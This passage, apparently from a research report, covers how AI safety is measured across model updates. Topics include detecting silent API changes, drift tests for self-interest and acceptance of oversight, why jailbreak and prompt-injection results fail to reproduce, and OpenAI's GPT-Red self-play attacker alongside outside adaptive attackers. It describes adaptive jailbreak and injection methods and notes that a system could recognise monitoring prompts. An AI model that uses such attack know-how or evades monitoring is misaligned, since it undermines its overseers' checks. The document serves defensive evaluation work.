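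Chauvin and colleagues (2025) made the comparison much cheaper by looking at probabilities instead of words. Before a model writes each token (a word or part of one), it assigns a probability to every possible token, and some APIs reveal the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers send the single letter "x", request one token, and repeat. For each token i, they average its log probability in an earlier batch (a_i) and a later batch (b_i), and then compute:

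S = average over tokens i of |a_i − b_i|

These numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, so the researchers pool the two batches, split them at random many times and recompute S for each split. If the original S is larger than nearly all of the recomputed values, something has changed. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

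They then watched 189 endpoints, each one model served by one provider, for more than four months. They flagged a change only when S was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Even with this cautious rule, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which suggests that a provider can keep a model stable if it wants to. When they asked about some of the earlier changes, two providers declined to give details and two did not reply.

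Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, revealed token probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore present a test that needs only the output. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model should always choose the most probable token. Then they search for prompts on which two tokens are practically tied and the model still alternates between them. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which the model gives the same answer every time. The same change would not affect the output on a prompt where one token is clearly the most probable.

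The researchers use five such prompts and sample each three times. If the ties are even, an unchanged model gives three identical answers to one prompt a quarter of the time, but does so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, or about 1,200 checks, so chance could produce one such reading. They counted only changes that lasted at least four days, and found eight. The provider Together AI confirmed one of these in its changelog. It had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

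*API-TAIL* (2026) aims to reduce the false alarms that serving software causes in tests for model substitution. It scores the API's answers with the claimed model and counts how often they contain text to which that model assigns a very low probability. It calibrates the count across legitimate settings and ways of serving the model, so that ordinary variation is not mistaken for substitution. This requires access to the claimed model's probabilities, so it suits models with public weights.

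None of these tests can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, and the cheapest can miss changes that matter for hardening. For example, if a provider removes a filter that blocked requests about weapons, the reply to "x" stays the same. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and keep returning the old answers to them, though Chauvin and colleagues (2025) think the damage to its reputation if caught would outweigh the benefit.

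### Measuring whether behaviour has drifted

Once someone knows that a model has changed, they still need to find out whether it has become less safe. Kaplan's test measures changes in a model's dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing harmful requests or accepting being shut down. He first checks that the test shows no change when nothing has changed, and then that it responds to changes of known size.

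For the zero check, every model answers every question twice and Kaplan compares the two sets of answers, so any difference is noise. In the self-interest test, the difference was statistically significant for two of the 40 model configurations, the number expected by chance at the usual 5% level.

Kaplan deliberately caused drift in two small open models with known weights, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. He fine-tuned them on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Every model received the same amount of training, so he could separate the effect of the harmful advice from the effect of fine-tuning itself. He then tested whether the models sought resources they didn't need, accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests.

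The smallest shift the instrument can detect depends on the model and the question. It reliably detects shifts in self-interest of about 3 percentage points when Qwen reasons before answering, and of 6.5 to 11 points in the noisier configurations. Its test of harmful requests, which matters most for hardening, has only 35 questions and detects no shift smaller than 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions. Rare failures require even more data. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version.

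A single overall score can hide a large change in one dimension. In a preliminary run covering seven dimensions, training on harmful advice lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but lowered the self-interest score by about 18. An 18-point fall in one of seven equally weighted dimensions lowers the average by less than three points, and gains elsewhere can offset that. Picking out the largest fall after seeing the results tends to exaggerate its size, so Kaplan tested again with new questions, and the self-interest score still fell by 12 points.

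In Kaplan's most surprising result, when three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen's self-interest score moved by only about 1 point with reasoning on, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points worse. A safety test run with reasoning on is therefore weak evidence of how the same model behaves with reasoning off. Claude Code's change of default from high to medium effort may matter much less, because in a related experiment about 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, hid most of the drift.

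Even the correct medical advice cut Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points, and Qwen's by 31 points with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than his main results, but they are a reason to retest refusals after an update unrelated to safety. He did not test any provider's real updates. His questions also look like test questions, so the instrument could miss drift in a model that behaves better on such questions.

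### Businesses that build on changing models

A business that builds on someone else's model has to decide whether an update is safe for its own product. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that the business write down what the model must do, group its tests by the kind of damage a failure would cause, and reject an update that fails any group, even if it scores better in others. For a coding assistant, the business might require that more than 95% of database programs pass their tests, that all structured output is valid, and that the security tests find no violations.

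A manual trial used 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Authentication and database functions stayed fairly stable from model to model, while structured output changed more. One model wrote JavaScript where the others had written Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data that a receiving program might not expect. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test, but the next day it failed a test of safe encoding.

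Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent change in the infrastructure, but they did too few runs to show it. An unchanged model that fails one time in five will pass three runs in a row about half the time. They also used Claude's web interface, which does not reveal exact versions, and they concede that they chose their prompts and thresholds by judgment. The trial shows that a small team can run such checks, but it provides little evidence of how often providers change models silently.

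The proposal also depends on the provider, because a business can refuse an update only while the old version is still available. If the provider has already redirected the model's name to the new version, the business can use the tests only to learn that it needs to rewrite its prompts or switch to another model.

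## Why published attack results often cannot be reproduced

A second team can check a published attack result in three ways. It can rerun the same attacks on the same version of the system, which tests whether the original figure was right. It can rerun them on a later version, which tests whether the weakness is still there. Or it can use its own attacks and judge, which tests whether the broader conclusion holds. The Association for Computing Machinery uses "reproducibility" for checks that rely on the original team's materials and "replicability" for checks with independently developed ones. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, adopt these definitions but warn that researchers use the two words inconsistently.

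Once a provider replaces the old version of a system with a hardened one, outsiders can only test a later version or design a new test, and neither can show that the original figure was wrong. If 30% of attacks worked in March and 2% work in June, the March result may have been a mistake, or the provider may have fixed the weakness. A new test is most useful for checking conclusions that don't depend on the version, such as whether web pages can hijack browser agents.

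### Withdrawn versions, patched attacks and secret tests

Reporting an attack makes it harder to check, because the developer then tries to block it. OpenAI patched ChatGPT Agent against one attack in a day. Anyone who tried that attack a week later would probably have seen it fail, and might have concluded that it had never worked.

A published attack that fails when rerun does not show that the weakness is gone. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) examines two families of jailbreaks and finds that even the best single setting of an attack fails on some requests for which other settings work. A developer who patches only the reported setting may leave the model vulnerable to the others.

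Developers also keep many of their attacks private. OpenAI, for example, did not publish most of the attacks its automated attacker found against Atlas. Outsiders can't repeat those tests on any version and can only design their own. Many prefer to study models with public weights, which nobody can withdraw. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) left out commercial models because providers often update or retire them without notice, and because sending harmful requests frequently got accounts suspended. Results on models with public weights are easier to check, but these are not the systems most people use.

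Some results cannot be reproduced because the researchers' own materials are incomplete, which is not the provider's fault. Angermeir and colleagues looked at 18 software engineering studies that used OpenAI's models and seemed to come with complete code and data. For 13 of them, the materials were too incomplete to run. None of the other five could be fully reproduced, though two seemed to be partly reproducible.

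Published attack results are easier to reproduce when the target model is still available. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents rebuild 30 published jailbreaks, eight of them using only the text of the original paper, and test each one under settings matched to the original. On average, the new success rate was 0.26 percentage points above the published one. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above, and the average gap in either direction was 5.7 points. The agents got an extra try when their version fell more than ten points short but not when it overshot, so the average success rate is slightly inflated. Still, most of the attacks worked about as well as originally reported.

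### Different answers at the same settings

A second team that runs the same attack on the same version of a model may get different answers, even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove the randomness. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes asking a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his place of birth as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

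The same attack can succeed or fail depending on how busy the server is, because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. This can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from that token.

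*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, controls the random draw of tokens but not these numerical differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of chips can also alter answers. The effect is greatest in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

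In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much such variation affects refusals. He sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, the label changed between seeds for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature zero and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Some of these changes came from the judge rather than the model.

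Engineers can remove the numerical variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version of the method. That slowdown is acceptable for a test, but outsiders can't choose how a commercial provider runs its servers. Exact repetition also has limited value for a safety claim. If the live product's answers vary, testers need to know how often it fails, and they can't learn that from one repeatable answer.

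### Errors by the judge

With thousands of answers to check, researchers usually have a program or another model judge whether each attack worked. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the choice of judge can change the measured success rate. They translated harmful requests into languages for which models have little training data. A judge that checked only for common refusal phrases counted 96% of these attacks as successes, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 2.7%. For one of the three target models, they reviewed 50 selected answers and found that 31 neither refused nor helped, but merely translated the request back into English.

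Language models make better judges than lists of phrases, but they still misjudge many of the answers that attacks produce. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed that only 1,437 of them (22%) were. The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the judges scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. One of them correctly labelled 45% of one model's answers to plain requests and 58% of another's.

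The title overstates the problem a little. The sample excluded answers that the first judge had passed as safe, most of which were probably plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies only to the doubtful cases. But those cases largely determine the attack success rate, especially for attacks that make many attempts. One method in the study sampled up to 10,000 answers per request, and the judge could raise a false alarm on each one. In one comparison, this method's success rate was the highest of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

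Judges can also miss real successes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful answers that a judge missed. A judge may also give identical answers different labels. Larsen found 154 requests to which one model had given exactly the same answer five times, and for nine of them his judge did not label all five answers the same way.

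Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula for the effect of such errors. If α is the true success rate, then on average:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (false alarm rate) × (1 − α)

When attacks rarely work, false positives make up most of the measured success rate. Suppose the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. If hardening cuts the true success rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the measured rate falls by only about a quarter, from 2.9% to 2.1%.

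That calculation assumes that the judge makes each kind of error equally often on both versions. Chouldechova and colleagues show that two systems with the same true attack success rate of 50% can score 60% and 46%, even if the judge labels about 80% of each system's answers correctly, because it makes different kinds of error on each. They cite an earlier report that judges often mistook a particular style of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. Hardening can change how a model words its refusals, so testers should recheck the judge against human labels for each new version.

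### What a few hundred attacks can show

Chance alone can make two careful teams disagree. Suppose 0.05% of attempts succeed and attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is then:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1,000 ≈ 39%

If one team reports a successful attack and a second team fails in 1,000 attempts, the second team hasn't refuted the first. If the attack succeeds on average once in 2,000 attempts, the second team had a 61% chance of seeing no successes. It would need about 6,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

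If no attack succeeds in 300 independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, because a system that fails 1% of the time would show no failures in 300 trials about 5% of the time. That limit is 20 times the 0.05% rate. The usual textbook confidence interval is useless here because it runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that no attack can work. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns more generally against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

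Comparing two versions takes even more data. Suppose 20 of 500 attacks (4%) succeed against the old version and 15 of 500 (3%) succeed against the new one. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −1.3 to +3.3 percentage points, so the new version could well be worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the developer would need about 5,300 independent attacks on each version. Replaying the same 500 attacks on both versions is more efficient, because only the attacks whose outcome changed matter. But even if five attacks stopped working and none started, a split that one-sided, in either direction, would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the two versions were equally vulnerable.

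These calculations treat every attack as independent, and real attack sets are full of relatives. When Google's Simula turns one catalogued attack into many variants, a filter that recognises the idea may stop them all. Statisticians describe the effect with a number ρ, which is 0 if variants of one attack are no more alike in outcome than unrelated attacks and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With m variants of each attack, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor of about:

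1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the 500 attacks are 50 ideas with ten variants each, and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the attacks are worth about 91 independent ones. At the extreme, where ρ is 1, a team that tries 30 variants of each of ten ideas without success has effectively made ten trials rather than 300. This raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 26%.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on maths problems. With 100 problems from 100 different templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% confidence interval, which ignores the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu found a much smaller effect for coding tasks from the same software project, so testers have to estimate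 ρ for their own attacks. A report should at least give the number of distinct ideas as well as the number of attacks.

### Attempts, attacks and scenarios

Two teams can also get different rates from the same results. Suppose a team tests ten scenarios with 20 attacks in each and tries every attack five times. Twelve attempts succeed, from eight attacks in four scenarios. The success rate is 1.2% if the team counts attempts, 4% if it counts attacks that worked at least once, and 40% if it counts scenarios in which any attack worked.

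| What the team counts | Successes | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 12 | 1,000 | 1.2% |
| Attacks that worked at least once | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| Scenarios in which any attack worked | 4 | 10 | 40% |

All three rates are correct. The rate per attempt is the most useful for an attacker who gets one chance, such as someone who sends a single email to a stranger's assistant. The rate per scenario is more relevant for someone who can keep trying, but it depends on how many attempts the team allowed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that for p = 1%, 90 attempts raise this chance to about 60%, even though the attack itself is no better.

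Published comparisons of attacks often ignore how many tries each attack made. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss one comparison in which a jailbreak that only varied the model's sampling settings scored 89%, while a rival that added a specially computed string scored 31%. The first drew 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising, and the second drew one. With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to an older Llama model 50 times each at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study with a slightly different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model.

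Changing the number of tries can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that wraps the request in a story with one that repeatedly rewrites it. With one answer for the story and up to 25 for the rewriting, the scores were 32% and 64%. When both could use up to five answers, the scores were 66% and 16%. (The change also left the rewriting attack with one starting point instead of five, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.)

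Readers usually can't convert one kind of success rate into another, such as a rate per attempt into the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeds at least once. Suppose two systems are each tested on 100 scenarios, and attacks succeed on average in 1% of attempts against both. The first system has a 1% rate in every scenario, while the second has a 100% rate in one scenario and 0% in the rest. After 100 attempts per scenario, an attacker will have succeeded at least once in about 63 scenarios against the first system and in one against the second. Readers need the results for each scenario to tell the two systems apart.

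Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must be based on the same definition of success, range of harmful goals and limits on the attacker. The test must also measure success accurately, which requires suitable requests and a judge whose errors don't favour one side of the comparison. A developer comparing versions before and after a patch can easily meet the first condition by keeping its procedure fixed, but comparisons between companies rarely meet it.

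Larsen recommends at least three answers per request, because the majority of three usually matches the majority of a larger sample. Three is a sensible minimum for finding a model's typical behaviour, but far too few for a safety claim about rare failures. A model that complies once in 20 tries would usually pass such a test, yet an attacker could soon get it to comply by repeating the request.

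### Making a result checkable later

To let others check a result after the next update, a team should record the following when it runs the test:

| Record | Details | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | Snapshot name, plus the versions of filters, hidden instructions, tools and routing | Shows which system failed |
| Date and time | Start and end of the test | Lets the provider find the build if one name covered several |
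| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, length limits | Lets others repeat the conditions |
| Number of attempts | Attempts per attack, attacks per scenario, rule for stopping | Shows what the rate means |
| Judge | Exact version, instructions, threshold and error rate against human labels | Separates changes in the system from errors in scoring |
| Logs | Every attempt and answer, including the failures | Lets others recount and rescore |
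| Archived copy | The whole system, in a form that still runs | Allows the same test on the same version |

Outsiders can record only some of this, because the provider rarely reveals the versions of its filters or hidden instructions. The logs are probably the record most worth the effort of keeping, because they take little space and a new judge can score old answers long after the model is no longer available. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because existing records lacked the necessary detail.

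Archiving the system is harder. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise doesn't mention filters or hidden instructions, which a tester would also need to study the old product. Outsiders also can't test stored weights unless someone runs the model. Anthropic retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes an exception, a model that Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026 but still offers to paying users, and to others through the API on request. The company hasn't promised to do the same for every future model.

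A developer that ships a new version every week can't keep every version running. It could store each one in full and start it only when a tester has a reason to examine it, giving priority to versions it has made public safety claims about.

Releasing attacks, logs and old model versions also creates risks. A working attack helps criminals as well as researchers, and it may stay dangerous after the patch if variants still work or if it succeeds against another company's model. Logs can contain harmful answers. An old version with weak safeguards would attract people whom the newer safeguards block, and the danger grows with the model's abilities. Letting anyone check a published percentage is a weak reason to give the public a capable model with known vulnerabilities.

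Restricted access avoids most of these problems. The developer can publish the counts, settings and scoring method immediately, and give the attacks, logs and archived version to a few trusted testers, such as the British and American government institutes that already attack OpenAI's safeguards. Those testers could run the same attack on the old and new versions to learn whether the original report was right and whether the patch worked. Everyone else would have to trust the testers, which is a drawback, but a smaller one than having to trust the developer alone. The developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the attack set, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Testers who receive the attacks a year later can then confirm that they have the original set.

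## When a system learns the red team's attacks and little else

A second team can rerun an archived set of attacks, confirm that hardening worked, and still learn little about how the system will handle the next attacker. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot reveals a novel's ending in response to 40% of librarian requests and 40% of crossword clues. The developer retrains it on librarian requests. Afterwards, 2% of new librarian requests work, but 35% of crossword clues still do. The chatbot has overfitted to its red team, which means that it now fails less often on attacks like those in its training but still fails often on others.

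Overfitting is a matter of degree. In this invented case, the success rate fell by 38 percentage points for librarian requests and by 5 for crossword clues, so about 13% of the improvement carried over. A developer who tests only with librarian requests can truthfully report a twentyfold drop in the success rate, but customers who want the ending will switch to crossword clues.

A spelling checker that has only memorised common mistakes is still useful, because nobody makes mistakes in order to beat it. But Nasr and colleagues argue that security applications can't count on such partial benefits, because real attacks will inevitably differ from those in the training data.

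### What a test can hold out

A developer can check for overfitting with a held-out test, which uses material that played no part in training. The strength of the evidence depends on what the developer held out. The table lists five possibilities, from weakest to strongest evidence, for an email assistant trained on the output of one automated attacker.

| Held out | Example of a test | What a good result leaves open |
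|---|---|---|
| Single attacks | The same attacker writes new emails for the same scenarios | Whether the assistant resists in other situations |
| Scenarios | The same attacker goes after invoices instead of medical letters | Whether it resists outside email |
| Domains | The same attacker hides instructions in computer code | Whether it resists attacks found in a different way |
| The attacking method | The developer's staff replace the trained attacker with a trial-and-error search | Whether it resists ideas the staff never had |
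| The attacker | Strangers attack with methods and goals of their own | Whether it resists later, better attackers |

Google's held-out variants of catalogued attacks belong in the first row.

The table leaves out whether the attacks adapt to the version under test. A developer could replay old emails from an attacker whose work was never used in training, and most might fail simply because they were written for another model. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections against browser agents, measured how much adaptation matters. On 1,024 tasks, the original injections succeeded against seven models only 0.49% to 4.00% of the time. When an attacker had up to 64 attempts per task and could revise the injection after each failure, it succeeded on 31% of tasks against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% against the other five.

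Extra attempts alone explain some of that rise, but at 0.49% per attempt they would give a success rate of at most about 27% after 64 attempts, so revision accounts for much of GPT-5.5's 65%. The static test also ranked the models wrongly. In that test, attacks succeeded about four times as often on Sonnet 5 (2.05%) as on GPT-5.5 (0.49%), but the adaptive attacker succeeded about twice as often on GPT-5.5 as on Sonnet 5.

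An adaptive attacker still tries only the techniques in its repertoire. *AutoPI* (2026) presents an automated red-teaming method organised around a list of techniques. It warns that a test that omits one of them can overstate robustness, however well the attacker adapts the others.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed in October 2025 that defences can perform far worse against attacks adapted to them than against a fixed set. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to work. Their automated methods included following the model's gradients, training an attacker by reinforcement learning, and repeatedly mutating the most promising attacks. They also ran a competition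 with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time. One filter that held up better than its rivals still failed 71% of the time.

Three of the defences train models on attack data. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injections. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for the static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office tasks while reading untrusted text. The mutating search raised that to 96%. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case the team tried against StruQ, and on all of a standard set of harmful requests against Circuit Breakers. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't just fooled the judge.

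The rate jumped from 2% to 96% because the adaptive attacker had new attacks as well as far more attempts and feedback. Nasr and colleagues did not try to measure how much harder each defence made the attacker's job. A defence that raised the number of attempts needed from ten to 10,000 could score just as badly in their tests but still be useful against casual attackers. Their result shows that the 2% figure doesn't hold against determined attackers, but it doesn't show that the training achieved nothing.

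On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. Hundreds of people who each rarely succeed can still beat every scenario between them, so a typical participant may well have been worse than the program. But people found working attacks in the 31% of cases where the program found none. A developer who hardened a system until that program always failed could not have concluded that people would fail too.

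According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers had already learned from image classifiers that training on attacks computed in advance did not generalise. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when researchers computed fresh attacks against them throughout training, and even then only to the kinds of attack used. Milad Nasr, the study's first author, later joined the team behind GPT-Red, OpenAI's attempt to apply a similar idea to language models on a large scale.

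### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders learn at the same time. Each round has the following steps:

1. The training program chooses a task, a defender, a harmful goal, and one place where the attacker may write, such as a single email or search result.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises the draft.
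3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and GPT-Red then earns nothing.
4. The defender works on its task with the final attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

As the defender learns to stop one strategy, GPT-Red's success rate dips until GPT-Red finds another. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights, and its training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model.

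In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, because one strategy that reliably beat its only opponent kept earning rewards. OpenAI also found that attackers trained against a fixed defender were effective mainly against that defender. An attacker can therefore overfit too, and a model trained against its attacks would see only a narrow range of them.

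OpenAI responded by using many defenders with different strengths, so that no single trick would work on all of them. To check this, it trained an attacker against nine fixed models and replayed the attacks found against each one on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weakness.

OpenAI reports that, in scenarios from a public competition, the finished GPT-Red found a working attack on the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The company adds that this does not make GPT-Red better than people in general, because people may find kinds of attack that it misses.

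OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, a family of three models released in July 2026 that consists of Sol (the most capable), Terra (a cheaper model) and Luna (the fastest). GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so its weights never adjusted to GPT-5.6.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.6

OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This is a harder test than a random split, because the model faces stronger attacks than any it trained on. OpenAI also held out one dataset from each domain (web search, for example) and the whole domain of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs.

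Two more tests used material from the public competition. In one, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in an internal copy of the competition's scenarios, trying out draft attacks on the model along the way. In the other, OpenAI replayed an archive of attacks written by human participants.

| Test | Attacker | What OpenAI held out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks, new datasets and agentic coding | GPT-Red | Single attacks, scenarios and one whole domain | GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% |
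| Copy of the competition | GPT-Red, adapting to GPT-5.6 | Scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Direct prompt injections | GPT-Red | Scenarios | 0.05% of attempts on Sol succeeded |
| Archive of human attacks | People, attacking earlier models | The attacker | No attack succeeded |

The automatic judge flagged one success among the human attacks, but a person who inspected it found a grading error. OpenAI ran the competition tests without the extra safeguards its products add to the model, so real attackers would presumably succeed less often.

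The failure rates for nominally the same property of the same model range from zero to almost 50%. Much of that spread comes from the choice of attacks. The strong half contains only attacks that had already worked unusually well, while the 0.05% is an average over everything GPT-Red tried. Reporting only the 0.05% therefore gives a very different impression from reporting only the results on the held-out sets.

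### What these results support

The results are good evidence that GPT-5.6 did more than memorise. It had never trained on agentic coding attacks, yet it resisted at least half of them, even though the selection was weighted towards hard cases elsewhere in the same set of tests. It also did better than GPT-5.1 on some attacks that OpenAI's software did not write, from Tensor Trust, an external benchmark based on an online game in which people attack each other's defences.

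GPT-Red supplied the attacks used to train GPT-5.6 and then did most of the testing. A new scenario or domain changes what an attack is about, but GPT-Red may still use the same techniques, which GPT-5.6 has been trained to resist. Of the six benchmarks for direct prompt injection in OpenAI's paper, five consist of attacks generated by OpenAI's own attackers. The trend over time has the same weakness. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's success rate fell steadily from GPT-5.3 onwards, but according to its paper, training with GPT-Red's predecessors began with GPT-5.2, so every model in that comparison had already been trained against GPT-Red or one of its predecessors.

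The archive of human attacks avoids this problem, but people wrote those attacks in late 2025 for earlier models and couldn't change their approach when GPT-5.6 resisted. Human attacks had also worked in only 13% of the comparable scenarios against GPT-5.1, so there was limited room for improvement. A perfect score on replayed attacks is a useful minimum, but it implies little about attackers who adapt. *BrowseSafe++* shows this with GPT-5.5, which went from 0.49% to 65%.

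More failed attempts by the same attacker would not show that the system can resist other attackers. Willison (2026) wrote that 6,000 failed attempts in one test gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. Any limit on the attack success rate calculated from those failures applies only to attackers like those who took part.

OpenAI's numbers therefore support a claim that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red's prompt injections, including many in unfamiliar settings. They are much weaker evidence that it resists attackers in general.

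The gains did not extend to every kind of failure either. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and attacks hidden in images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, without the surrounding safeguards, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5.

### Outside tests of GPT-5.6 and its successor

An independent adaptive test would use an attacker that had no part in the training and can learn from the version under test. Two sets of outside results on prompt injection come close to such a test, and both are less favourable than OpenAI's.

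The first is a benchmark of indirect prompt injections whose results appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the comparison. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5, so the training with GPT-Red made almost no difference on this benchmark.

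The 20.0% is consistent with OpenAI's figure of under 4%, which counts single attempts. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on the outside benchmark. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, at least one of 15 attempts would have succeeded in about 38% of scenarios, so the successes probably clustered in certain scenarios. The lack of progress since GPT-5.5 does conflict with OpenAI's account. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had an interest in the comparison, in which its own model did best, at 2.0% within 15 attempts. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the test and check whether Anthropic's model had been trained on similar attacks.

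Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained an attacker of their own at two American universities. They began with a small open model and could see only the target's answers, not its internal workings. At first they got nowhere, because an attacker that never succeeds earns no reward and has nothing to learn from. In this kind of training, the attacker writes a group of K attacks for each case and learns by comparing those that worked with those that failed. If each attack succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group contains both kinds is:

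1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

If one attack in 10,000 succeeds and attacks are grouped in tens, the attacker can learn from only about one group in 1,000. Yin and colleagues therefore trained it against increasingly resistant targets, first the older GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6 Luna, then GPT-5.6 Terra. On a benchmark of 560 cases, the trained attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. They did not test it against Sol.

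Two of their failed versions used leading methods of training an attacker and scored 0% against Luna. A third, which started the series with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano, scored 1.4%. Starting with GPT-5-nano gave 87.5% even before the attacker had trained on Terra. A tester who had stopped after any of these failed versions could have reported, in good faith, that an adaptive attacker almost never beat Luna.

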